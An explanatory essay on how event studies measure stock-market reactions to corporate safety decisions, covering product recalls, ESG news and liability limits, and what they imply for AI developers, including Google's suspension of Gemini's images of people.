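# How stock markets price corporate decisions made for safety or ethical reasons, and what this means for AI developers

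## What a share price can say about a safety decision

Companies sometimes give up profit to reduce a risk. A carmaker recalls a model before anyone gets hurt, or an AI developer holds back a system it could already sell. Economists often use the stock market to estimate what such a decision costs a company's owners, because a share is a claim on future profits and its price moves within minutes when investors change their expectations of those profits. The usual method is the event study, which estimates how news affects a company's value from the movement of its share price around the announcement.

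Any loss to shareholders when a company pays for safety takes years to show in its accounts, and by then much else has happened to the company. The share price moves the same day, but it also moves for many other reasons, and it reflects a harm only to the extent that the harm would have reached shareholders. Both problems also apply to any AI developer whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

### How an event study works

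Event studies go back at least to 1933, when James Dolley looked at 95 share splits and found that the price had risen in 57 of them. Researchers have since settled on a standard method, which *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes.

The researcher first fixes the event date, the first day investors could trade on the news. The window around it usually includes the following day too, since companies often make announcements after the market closes. It can also include the day before, in case the news leaked early, as Ergen Keleş and Ülengin (2019) explain in *Issues in the Use of the Event Study Methodology*, a review of research on product recalls.

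Next comes the estimation window, a stretch of perhaps 120 trading days before the event, which shows how the share normally moves with the market. Over those days the researcher fits a straight line, the market model:

R = a + b × Rm + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. The number a is the share's average return when the index doesn't move, b is how strongly the share follows the index, and e is the part of the day's return that the line doesn't explain.

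For each day of the event window, the researcher puts the index's actual return into the fitted line to get the share's expected return without the news. The share's actual return minus this expected return is the abnormal return, and the sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).

Share prices often move for no visible reason, so a CAR means little until it is compared with the share's usual volatility. If the daily abnormal return e has a standard deviation of s, the CAR over n days has a standard error of about s × √n. If the event had no effect, a CAR more than 1.96 standard errors from zero would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and researchers conventionally call a CAR that large significant.

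Suppose a company worth $20 billion announces a voluntary recall on a Tuesday. Its estimation window gave a = 0.02% and b = 1.2. On Tuesday the index rises 0.5% and the share falls 2.4%. The expected return was 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.62%, so the abnormal return is −2.4 − 0.62 = −3.02%. On Wednesday the index falls 0.3% and the share falls 0.1%, against an expected −0.34%, so the abnormal return is +0.24%. The two abnormal returns add up to a CAR of −2.78%, or about $556 million of the company's value. A newspaper would probably report that the recall had reduced the company's value by half a billion dollars.

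A fall of this size does not show whether the recall hurt shareholders at all, because share prices often move this much over two days for other reasons. In *Using Daily Stock Returns*, Brown and Warner (1985) drew thousands of random pairings of US shares and dates between 1962 and 1979, and found that the unexplained daily movement had an average standard deviation of about 2.5%. If the invented company is typical in this respect, its two-day CAR has a standard error of 2.5 × √2 = 3.54%. The fall is then only 0.8 standard errors from zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.7% to +4.2%, or from a loss of $1.9 billion to a gain of $0.8 billion.

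Averaging across companies helps because the noise in their returns cancels out. If 200 similar companies announce recalls on unrelated dates, the standard error of their average CAR is 3.54 / √200 = 0.25%. An average of −2.78% would be eleven standard errors below zero, and even an average of −0.5% would just pass the test.

MacKinlay calculated how likely the test is to detect a real effect. The figures below are for a CAR with a standard deviation of 4%, which he considers roughly right for a window of several days, or for a single day when the event itself makes the share more volatile.

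| Companies in the sample | True effect of 0.5% | True effect of 1% | True effect of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 20 | 9% | 20% | 61% |
| 50 | 14% | 42% | 94% |
| 200 | 42% | 94% | 100% |

The test gives a significant result 5% of the time even when nothing has happened. For a single company, shown in the top row, a real loss of 2% raises that chance to only 8%.

Knowing the exact day of an event matters nearly as much as having a large sample. Brown and Warner added 1% to the returns of 50 shares and counted how often the test found a significant effect. The result was significant in 80% of trials when they knew the day, but in only 13% when the extra 1% could have fallen on any of eleven days. A controversy that emerges gradually over two weeks is therefore a poor subject for an event study.

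Single cases still have some value, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, seem right to treat single-company results as case studies and rely mainly on averages. The usual significance test also has the wrong error rates for one company on one day. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* documents this with US share data from 2000 to 2007 and proposes a simple alternative, which ranks the event day against the company's own earlier abnormal returns. With 120 earlier days, a fall would count as significant at the 5% level if it was about as bad as the six worst of them.

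Brav and Heaton's *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* describes a subtler problem. When a test has little power, the estimates that reach significance overstate the true effect on average. The invented company needs a CAR beyond 6.9% in either direction to reach significance. If the recall's true effect were −2%, any statistically significant fall would be more than three times that size. Single cases mostly become famous because the price moved a lot, so this bias probably affects many anecdotes about markets and ethics.

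### Where the measurement goes wrong

A large sample cures noise. It does nothing for errors that point the same way in every case.

Anticipation is the most common of these. If a decision takes 4% off a company's value and investors already thought it 75% likely, the announcement moves the price by only 1%, because the other three points came off earlier. MacKinlay's example, which uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large US companies, shows this pattern. When profits beat forecasts, the shares had an average abnormal return of 0.97% on the day, but they had already gained 1.0% over the previous twenty trading days. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, found an average cumulative abnormal return indistinguishable from zero across 201 large American car recalls, and suggested that investors expect recalls and have already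 priced them in. That may be so, but the result would be the same if recalls cost shareholders very little.

A share price can drift before an announcement even when investors haven't anticipated the news. Shares that are about to join the S&P 500 tend to rise before the announcement, and many people have attributed this to investors guessing the news and buying early. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared those shares with portfolios that had tracked them more closely than the standard models do, the early rise disappeared.

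The same two economists show that abnormal returns are misleading when the whole market is swinging. If the estimate of b is off by 0.3, a market move of 0.5% produces a negligible error of 0.15%, but a move of 6% produces an error of 1.8%, as large as many of the effects researchers hope to find. A well-known study had estimated large gains for companies with political connections to the incoming US Treasury Secretary in 2008, when the market moved more than 6% on several of the relevant days. When the two economists reworked the study, those gains disappeared. Newly listed shares pose a related problem because they lack a proper estimation window. Researchers can instead set a to zero and b to one, which means subtracting the index's return from the share's, but MacKinlay advises this only when there is no alternative.

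Companies choose whether to make a safety-motivated decision, and those that do are likely to be the ones for which it costs little, or whose managers know that a hidden problem is serious. Their average price reaction is therefore a weak guide to what would happen to a company that had decided the other way and then came under pressure to change course. Random assignment would solve this problem, and the closest practical substitute is to compare shareholder proposals that barely pass with those that barely fail.

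Short windows also have a drawback. A recall might pay for itself through ten years of customer trust, but a two-day window captures only what investors expect of those ten years. Lengthening the window lets small errors in the expected return add up over months. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that the long-run losses some studies attribute to companies that buy other companies depend heavily on the model of normal returns.

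American courts rely on event studies in securities fraud cases, and *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* describes some of what judges wrongly expect from them. Judges expect the method to separate the effects of several pieces of news released on the same day, which it mostly can't do. Confounding events, meaning other news in the same days that could also have moved the price, average out over a large sample only if they are unrelated to the decision. They are related when a company saves a costly announcement for the day it reports good results. Judges also wrongly expect event studies to separate the effect of the facts from investors' irrational reaction to them. When Justice Samuel Alito asked how well they do this during the Halliburton case of 2014, a lawyer replied that they were "very effective" at it. But an event study can only establish that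 a price change was unusual. If investors habitually underestimate the risk of rare disasters, the study's results will reflect the same mistake.

### What goes into a price reaction

Suppose the measurement is clean. The CAR still lumps together several different things.

A safety decision changes a company's expected cash flows because the company bears a cost now and avoids some chance of lawsuits, fines and lost customers later. The decision may also change the discount rate, which is the annual return investors require for holding the company's shares. A company that pays out $1 billion a year for ever is worth $12.5 billion to investors who require 8%, and $12.8 billion if they come to think it safer and accept 7.8%. In standard theory, the discount rate depends mainly on risks that investors can't reduce by holding shares in many companies. The risk of a fire at one company's factory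 therefore affects its expected cash flows but not its discount rate.

Some investors will also pay more for shares in a company that behaves ethically, even if it earns less. Other investors will sell to them at the higher price, so the size of this effect depends on how much money each group has to invest.

Information is the hardest component to deal with. Investors learn something about the product from a safety decision, because managers presumably had a reason for it. They also learn about the managers, who may be more careful than investors had supposed, or more willing to sacrifice profit again next year. A decision that makes shareholders richer can therefore still lower the share price if investors take it as bad news about the product or the managers.

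Suppose a carmaker is worth $10 billion if its brakes are sound, and investors see a 10% chance that they are faulty. If the brakes are faulty, leaving the cars on the road would eventually cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, while a recall would cost $300 million. The company discovers the fault and recalls the cars, which makes it worth $9.7 billion. It would have been worth $9 billion if it had stayed silent, so the recall saves shareholders $700 million. How the share price reacts to the recall, though, depends on what investors believed the day before.

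| What investors believed before the recall | Value before | Value after | Price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a fault, and the company would hide it | $9.90bn | $9.70bn | −2.0% |
| 10% chance of a fault, and the company would recall the cars | $9.97bn | $9.70bn | −2.7% |
| The fault is already public, and the company will do nothing | $9.00bn | $9.70bn | +7.8% |

In the first row, the bad news about the brakes takes $900 million off the company's value and the recall puts $700 million back. An event study measures only the net loss of $200 million. In the second row, the company that investors trust suffers the larger fall, because they had never marked it down for a possible cover-up. Their trust had made it worth an extra $70 million all along, which no event window can capture.

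A fall in the share price after a recall is very weak evidence that investors punish safety. A fair test has to compare companies that had similar defects but differed in how early they acted.

### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

The carmaker in the example would have paid for its own faulty brakes through liability, lost customers or regulation. This is an internalised risk, meaning that its cost falls on the company itself. Investors have a selfish reason to welcome spending to reduce such a risk, provided the spending is less than the losses it prevents.

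External harm is harm that falls on people outside the company and does not reduce its profits. Spending to prevent it appears in the company's accounts as a cost, but other people get the benefit. A few investors may like the decision for ethical reasons, and others may suspect that a court or regulator would eventually have made the company pay for the harm. Without such investors, the share price will probably fall.

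Liability law makes harm to others a financial risk for a company's shareholders, but because their liability is limited, they can lose no more than their shares are worth. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) relays Henry Manne's argument that large public companies could not exist without this limit. Every share would put its owner's whole fortune at risk, so wealthy people would be reluctant to make small investments, and they would own fewer companies and watch each one more closely. Limited liability therefore lets investors worry less about how a company might ruin other people. Hou, a finance researcher at Cambridge, gives the example of the Manville Corporation, which concealed the health effects of its asbestos for decades. By 1982 it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits and filed for bankruptcy, but none of its shareholders was personally liable.

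Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". In the classic analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In his model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L. A risk-neutral injurer with assets of only y instead minimises x + p(x) × y. When y is smaller than L, the injurer takes too little care, and when y is small enough, none. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. He found the problem milder where the law holds injurers liable only if they were careless, because taking proper care then frees them from liability.

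The same reasoning applies to a share price. Suppose a company worth $20 billion can spend $300 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit to the world is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the measure is well worth its cost. But shareholders can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected benefit is only 1% of that, or $200 million. After paying for the measure, the company is worth $100 million less, a fall of 0.5%. If the company were worth $200 billion, with everything else unchanged, its shareholders would bear the full loss from a disaster, and the measure would raise its value by $700 million. If the $20 billion company had no legal liability for the disaster, its value would fall by the full $300 million.

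There is evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, cites empirical studies of environmental liability that found a strong judgment-proof effect. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers of the most advanced AI models are judgment-proof in the same way and should be legally required to buy insurance, following the precedent of nuclear power. The requirement is necessary because a company has no interest in insuring itself against claims that it could never pay. Compulsory insurance would also change what investors see. If the insurer charges according to risk, the chance of a distant catastrophe adds to the premium every year, and a safety measure that lowers the premium raises profits now. However, Shavell warns that insurance can make carelessness worse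 if the insurer can't observe how much care the company takes, and it is unclear how well an insurer could observe that inside an AI developer.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would create no liability, because nobody would be left to sue or collect damages. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirises the problem of valuing an AI company under that risk in a mock share prospectus. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models it formally in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of the paper to his specification, and his preface warns that one of its propositions is wrong, though not the one used here. Investors in the model buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI, which raises the price of those shares relative to others. The insurance pays out only if people survive, so the model multiplies its payoff by 1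 − ξ, where ξ is the chance that an AI breakthrough ends in extinction. The higher ξ is, the smaller the premium on AI shares.

Investors would therefore gain from a lower risk of extinction, since their shares would be worth more. But they would gain on every AI share, whichever developer had paid for the precaution, and to some extent on other shares too. If one developer's decision made the world safer and the whole market rose in response, an event study would miss the gain, because the market model would count the rise as part of the market return, Rm, and subtract it. The developer's abnormal return would then consist mostly of the cost of the precaution.

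## Product recalls: is acting early punished?

Economists know more about product recalls than about any other safety decision, because there are thousands of recalls, regulators record the dates, and the defects range from a missing label to an exploding airbag. Most of the risk is internalised, meaning that it falls on the company, so investors should welcome a recall that prevents larger losses. But it is hard to separate their reaction to the recall from their reaction to the defect.

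### What a recall costs shareholders

Research on the subject starts with Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), which covers American recalls of drugs and cars. Shareholders lost far more than the companies spent on repairing or destroying the defective products, about twelve times as much by one estimate. Jarrell and Peltzman couldn't determine what caused the rest of the loss, though lost sales, lawsuits and damaged goodwill are the obvious candidates. Across the 116 car recalls they studied between 1967 and 1981, the average abnormal return around the announcement was −0.81%.

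Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) soon challenged the car result. They re-examined the recalls of 1975 to 1981, corrected some problems of method, reclassified part of the data and found little evidence of a significant effect. Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, then followed three American and three Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992 and did find notable losses on average. In those years the American companies recalled between 44% and 50% of the cars they sold, according to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*. When recalls are that common, an ordinary one is barely news, which fits Stephan's finding of no average effect.

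Most studies that find that recalls affect carmakers' share prices find a small effect. Bromiley and Marcus estimated abnormal returns of about −0.3% a day for 119 car recalls, as Zhao, Li and Flynn (2013) report in *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China*. Bromiley and Marcus compared this loss with what a carmaker could gain by selling defective cars, and concluded that it was too small to deter carmakers from doing so.

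The average loss also overstates the effect of a typical recall, because a few disasters account for much of it. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) examined 296 recalls worldwide that the Wall Street Journal covered between 2005 and 2014. The average three-day CAR was −1.87%, or $363 million per company, but the median was only −0.22%, and the median loss was $56 million. The average CAR was −6.7% for defects that could kill or severely injure someone, −1.1% for those that could cause lesser injuries, and −0.5% for those unlikely to hurt anyone.

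In one of the disasters, Bridgestone recalled 6.5 million Firestone tyres in August 2000, many of them on Ford Explorers, after a series of rollover accidents. Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin (2004), in *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited*, found that Bridgestone and Ford at first lost far more market value than the recall itself could cost. The losses roughly matched a near-worst-case estimate of the possible consequences, including lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales. Both companies regained their value as the actual costs became known.

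Govindaraj and colleagues call this an overreaction. They may be right, but they had to estimate the worst case themselves, and investors will seem to have panicked whenever a company's troubles end better than they feared. If it was an overreaction, some of the excess loss that Jarrell and Peltzman found may also have been temporary. Measuring returns over only a few days would miss the later recovery and make the loss look permanent.

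A recall also affects other companies' share prices. Firestone's and Ford's main competitors gained, presumably because customers switched to them. *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each and found that the shares of the carmakers' suppliers fell by 0.40% on average, and by more for suppliers that depended more on the recalling carmaker for revenue. The sample has 896 carmaker-supplier pairs, but they come from only 27 recalls, so it contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

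### Proactive and passive recalls

A proactive recall is one that a company starts before injuries are reported or a regulator forces it to. A passive recall comes later. If investors punish companies for acting early, share prices should fall more after proactive recalls than after passive recalls of similar products.

In *Does a Firm's Product Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), Chen, Ganesan and Liu reported that proactive recalls hurt a company's stock price more than passive ones. They studied American recalls under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates toys, appliances and other household goods. Zhao and colleagues used a similar definition of "proactive" for 42 recalls by listed Chinese companies and found that passive recalls hurt the stock price more. Bernon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

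| | Chen, Ganesan and Liu | Zhao and colleagues | Bernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | US consumer products, 1996–2007 | Chinese companies, 2002–2011 | Worldwide, 2005–2014 |
| Proactive / passive | 38 / 115 | 19 / 23 | 98 / 136 |
| Window for the comparison | Announcement day | Day after the announcement | Three days |
| Proactive | −0.6% | −0.45 standard deviations | −1.1% |
| Passive | +0.38% | −1.10 standard deviations | −2.5% |

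The American returns in the table come from a summary by Zhao and colleagues that includes only 24 proactive and 65 passive recalls, so the returns may describe only part of the sample. For the Chinese recalls, the comparison uses each share's abnormal return divided by its usual daily volatility. The average CAR for all 42 Chinese recalls was −2.52% over two days, a much larger drop than in most American studies.

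Chen, Ganesan and Liu explain their result by arguing that when a company acts before anyone has complained, investors assume it knows about serious hidden losses. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to predict the opposite. In their account, a company with a minor defect is willing to come forward, while a company with a serious one waits for a regulator to intervene. Signalling theory can explain either result, so it is a poor way to settle the dispute.

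Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues found that carmakers took longer to recall cars when the defect was more severe, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, as Vath (2017) describes in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*. Jayachandran suggests that nobody wants to own up to a serious fault, and that serious faults also take longer to investigate. If household goods follow the same pattern, investors should take an early recall as a sign of a milder defect. The hidden-loss explanation would then require investors to mistakenly take it as a sign of a worse one.

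Another possible explanation is that some investors see passive recalls coming. By the time a company announces one, they may already know about the injuries and have sold their shares, so the announcement moves the price very little. Investors might even be relieved, which would fit the small gain after passive recalls in the American sample. A proactive recall is more likely to be a complete surprise. I put only moderate weight on this explanation for consumer products because American law restricts what the CPSC can disclose about a named company before a recall.

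The two countries' recall systems also differ. Americans often hear about recalls for minor hazards, whereas China had no recall system for food, drugs, toys or electronics until 2007, and recalls there were still unusual enough to suggest a scandal. A passive recall in the American sample might involve a toaster that drew a few complaints, while the Chinese sample includes milk that Yili recalled in 2008 after inspectors found it contained melamine, an industrial chemical that can kill.

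The industries differ even more, and this is the most serious problem with the Chinese result. Of the 42 recalls, 20 involved cars, and the other 22 were all passive. There were 19 proactive recalls, so all of them must have involved cars, leaving one passive car recall. Comparing proactive with passive recalls is therefore almost the same as comparing carmakers with companies that sell food, drugs and electronics. Only the one passive car recall could help separate the effect of acting early from the effect of industry. The difference in returns was also significant only at the 10% level.

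The American result has less obvious flaws, but it is fragile. If the shares were as volatile as those Brown and Warner studied, the gap of about one percentage point would be roughly two standard errors in the full sample and less in the smaller one.

Bernon and colleagues have the most data, but their results don't establish their conclusion that investors punish only passive recalls. They base it on the average fall being significant after passive recalls but not after proactive ones, which can happen even when the two averages hardly differ. Their direct test found no significant difference (p = 0.37), but it included 62 recalls that they had not classified as proactive or passive. With those excluded, proactive recalls did 1.4 points better than passive ones, with a standard error of about 1.0 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 points worse to 3.4 points better. These figures make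 a large penalty for acting early look unlikely, unless the proactive recalls involved much milder defects, which they may well have.

Readers also need to check how each study defines "proactive". *Stock market reactions to US Consumer Product Safety Commission enforcement actions* (Ameer and Othman, 2023) applies the word to any recall that a company started voluntarily. Its sample was 155 companies that had paid fines for reporting defects too late, and 124 of them counted as proactive under this definition. Customers had already reported 1,271 injuries from those companies' products.

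### Companies that waited

A company that knows about a defect and doesn't recall the product early often recalls it later, so the cost of delay matters as much as the cost of acting early.

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues found that carmakers' share prices fell further the longer they took to issue a recall. This is the most direct evidence that investors prefer early action. But severe defects also took longer to recall, so investors may have been reacting to the severity of the defect and not to the delay. The estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers could measure severity.

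Investors do seem to penalise one kind of early action, recalling before competitors do. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, in *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), examined 3,117 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013 and found that 73% of them came in clusters. The average cluster began after 16 days without recalls, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The company that recalled first had a fall in share price up to 67% larger than those that followed, and the penalty grew with the time since the last recall, as Roddel (2021) reports in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*.

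A 67% increase is small in absolute terms here, since it would turn a fall of 0.3% into one of 0.5%. Part of it could also come from anticipation. If investors expect other carmakers to follow the first, they may mark down those companies' shares straight away, and the shares will then fall less when the later recalls are announced. Still, a manager who watches the share price has a reason to wait for another carmaker to announce a recall first. Mukherjee and colleagues think that carmakers do wait, perhaps without realising it. One remedy would be to require carmakers to tell the regulator when they first learned of a defect, as makers of drugs and medical devices already must.

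*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) found a similar advantage to waiting in car recalls from 2010 to 2015, although it shrank as the delay grew. But going first helped sales, and companies did worse when they took a long time to offer owners a repair. Customers and investors may therefore respond differently to the timing of a recall, at least for a while.

Managers have other reasons to delay that event studies of recalls would not detect. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2018) reports that carmakers postpone large safety recalls until they have refinanced debt that is about to mature. Lenders can thus affect the timing of a safety decision before shareholders hear of the defect. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) write that managers may also suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging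 their careers.

The obvious test is how companies fare after regulators catch them hiding a defect. In Ameer and Othman's sample, companies took an average of 885 days after the first complaint or injury to tell the CPSC about a hazard. Black & Decker took 4,350 days (about twelve years) to disclose a defect in its cordless electric lawnmowers. The median fine was $800,000, which is trivial for a large company, so the threat of discovery would matter only if investors imposed a far larger penalty.

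Ameer and Othman state in their abstract that investors reacted negatively to late reporting, but their results don't support this. For both the recalls and the later settlements with the CPSC, the cumulative abnormal returns were mostly indistinguishable from zero, and they reject both of their hypotheses. The percentages they report imply that the test of recalls used only about 29 companies. By MacKinlay's calculations, a sample of that size would usually miss a true effect of 1%. The study therefore gives no good evidence that investors either punish or tolerate concealment.

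### The long run

Most of these studies cover only a few days. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) used 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015 to estimate both the immediate abnormal returns and the returns on long-term portfolios of the companies' shares.

Larger recalls were associated with persistently lower returns. The damage was smaller when the company recalled the product voluntarily and made more effort to remedy the problem. In the short run, both of these were associated with greater damage, according to a 2017 Texas A&M University article with the same title. Advertising the brand also reduced the damage, while advertising discounts and offers increased it.

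This is encouraging for managers who want to act early, and it could reconcile the American short-run result with the idea that honesty pays. But it requires investors to misjudge voluntary recalls at first and correct themselves slowly. That is a strong assumption, because anyone who noticed the pattern could profit by buying the shares. Long-run estimates are also sensitive to the model of normal returns. And a voluntary recall is not necessarily an early one, since a company may start it after people have been hurt.

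The most famous recall is Johnson & Johnson's 1982 recall of Tylenol, its best-selling painkiller. In late September and early October, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Within days the company recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, at a cost of more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 37% to 7%, but the company brought the product back in tamper-resistant packaging, and within a year its market share had recovered to about 30%. The company's share price fell sharply at first but was back near its earlier high after about two months.

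The share price is weak evidence for the lesson business schools often draw from this case, that investors reward a company for doing the right thing. American shares rose by about 15% overall in October and November 1982, so a share that had only returned to its old price was still about 13% behind the market. *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) estimated that the poisonings cost Johnson & Johnson's shareholders $1.24 billion, or about 14% of the company's value. The loss was again more than ten times the cost of the recall, even though the company had done nothing wrong.

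The fall in the share price doesn't mean the recall was a mistake. Investors learned of the deaths before the national recall, so much of the fall had nothing to do with the company's decision. Without the recall, Tylenol might never have recovered, and the loss could have been much larger. But nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the case shows only that a brand can survive a disaster when its owner acts quickly.

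### Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people

AI developers can withdraw a product much faster than carmakers can. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its AI model Gemini from generating images of people. Users had been sharing pictures in which Gemini misrepresented the ethnicity of America's founders and of German soldiers in the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases where this made no sense.

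On the day of the suspension, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose by about 1%, while the S&P 500 rose by 2.1%. Neither moved much on Friday. On Monday 26 February, Alphabet fell by 4.4% and the index by 0.4%. News reports put Alphabet's loss at about $90 billion.

An event study makes this look less impressive. Subtracting the index's return from Alphabet's gives a CAR of about −1.2% for the Thursday and Friday. If Alphabet's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.5%, which is plausible for so large a company, the standard error over two days is 2.1%, so this fall is well within the normal range. Monday's abnormal return of −4.0% is unusually large, but it came two trading days after the announcement, and a researcher who sees the prices before choosing which day to test will nearly always find a result that looks significant.

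There was also a lot of other news. Unusually strong results from the chipmaker Nvidia preceded Thursday's rally and affected technology shares very unevenly. Over the weekend, users circulated odd written answers from Gemini, and some analysts began to ask whether Google was falling behind in AI. On Monday, Microsoft announced a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral, and the US Supreme Court heard a case about how far states can regulate content on platforms such as Google's YouTube.

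Even if the whole fall was due to Gemini, the suspension probably didn't cause it. The faulty images were already public, which makes this the equivalent of a passive recall, and the feature earned next to nothing compared with Google's advertising. The $90 billion loss makes more sense as investors' judgement of Google's competence in AI. On 18 March, after reports that Apple was in talks to put Gemini on the iPhone, Alphabet's shares rose by more than 4%, to above their price before the suspension. The suspension was still in place, and Google did not begin restoring images of people until late August.

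## ESG controversies and good news

A recall gives investors bad news about a product and news of a responsible decision on the same day. Other news about a company's conduct, such as an oil spill or a voluntary cut in pollution, is easier to classify as good or bad, so researchers can compare how investors respond to each. Investors and rating firms call these environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Event studies generally find that bad ESG news lowers share prices slightly, but their results for good news differ.

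### Good news that investors disliked

Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, drew his sample from the files of KLD, a firm that rated American companies on their treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. KLD's analysts searched the press and other public reports for relevant events and classified each as positive or negative under one of seven headings. Krüger left out corporate governance, found the date each event became public and removed events that coincided with other important company news. That left 2,116 events at 745 companies between 2001 and 2007, of which 1,542 were negative and 574 positive. Nearly half of the negative events concerned products, such as safety problems or fraudulent marketing. The positive events were mostly about diversity, employees, local communities and the environment.

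The table gives the average CAR over the 21 trading days centred on the event.

| Subject of the news | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|
| All events | −1.31% | −0.47% |
| Communities | −3.33% | −1.61% |
| Environment | −3.03% | −1.37% |
| Products | −1.22% | +0.41% |
| Employees | −0.94% | +0.59% |
| Diversity | −0.84% | −0.56% |
| Human rights | +0.17% | +0.02% |

The overall fall after bad news is more than six standard errors from zero. The fall after good news is much less certain. If good news had no effect, a fall that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the fall disappears over an 11-day window. Most figures for individual subjects are rough because they come from fewer than 200 events.

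Krüger attributes the fall after good news to managers sometimes spending shareholders' money on their own reputations. For example, a chief executive can become popular in town by giving company money to local charities. Krüger tested this explanation in two ways.

The first test used companies' cash and debt, on the theory that managers with plenty of cash and little debt have the most freedom to waste money. Investors did react worse to good news at such companies. An extra ten percentage points of assets held in cash was associated with a CAR about half a percentage point lower, or a full point lower after controlling for credit ratings. But cash and debt explained very little of the variation between events.

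The second test grouped companies by their record. After good environmental news, shares fell by an average of 2.5% if KLD had listed no environmental concerns about the company, and rose by 1.1% if it had listed at least one. News about employees and human rights showed a similar pattern, and the earlier concern generally had to be about the same subject as the news. Krüger concludes that investors like good conduct when it repairs earlier harm.

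I don't think vain managers are needed to explain these results, though. A company with a pollution problem faces fines and lawsuits, so cleaning up reduces an internalised risk. A company that is already clean has less to save, and more of the benefit from any further effort goes to outsiders, so its shareholders could lose money even if its managers have good motives. Good news from a notorious polluter may also be a bigger surprise. Krüger's second test can't distinguish between these explanations.

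He also suggests that only large companies may be penalized for unprompted good conduct, because the penalty mostly loses statistical significance when he controls for size. This looks like a misreading, because with that control added, he is testing the predicted reaction for a company worth $1 million, far smaller than almost any in his sample. For environmental and community news, size made almost no difference to the reaction.

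### Environmental news in the Wall Street Journal

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) found that investors rewarded good conduct. Flammer searched the Wall Street Journal from 1980 to 2009 for terms such as "pollution", "hazardous waste" and "recycling", and kept 273 articles about companies listed in the United States. Over the day of publication and the day before, the average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was +0.84% for the 117 articles about responsible conduct and −0.65% for the 156 about harmful conduct. Both are about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Exxon, which spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, accounts for 36 of the articles about harmful conduct, but excluding the company hardly changes the result.

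The difference in period doesn't explain why Flammer and Krüger disagree. In the decade that includes all of Krüger's data, Flammer still found a gain after good news, though a smaller and less certain one.

| Flammer's two-day CAR | 1980–89 | 1990–99 | 2000–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible conduct | +1.19% | +0.89% | +0.68% |
| Harmful conduct | −0.42% | −0.66% | −1.12% |

Flammer argues that as environmentally responsible behavior became normal, companies earned less credit for it and more blame for falling short. The change between the first and last decades is only about one standard error in each row, but the trends are statistically significant in regressions that control for company characteristics.

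The choice of events probably matters more. KLD's positive events include places in corporate rankings and gifts to charity, which have little to do with profits. A business newspaper is more likely to report a green initiative that its readers could make money from. Flammer's example is Walmart's 2005 plan to cut waste and use renewable energy, which the New York Times said might also lower the company's costs. Her window also includes the day before publication, so editors could have seen the share price jump or slump before deciding to run the story. If that influenced their choice, it would exaggerate the reaction to both good and bad news. Her later work on shareholder votes largely avoids this problem, because nobody picks the votes for their newsworthiness.

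Flammer's results also depend on the length of the window. The CAR was still +0.80% from five days before a favorable article to five days after it, but −0.14% from ten days before to twenty days after. For harmful conduct, the loss over the longer window was 0.91%, slightly more than over two days. The standard error over 31 days is about one percentage point, so these figures don't show that the gain reversed, and a small effect is hard to detect over a window that long.

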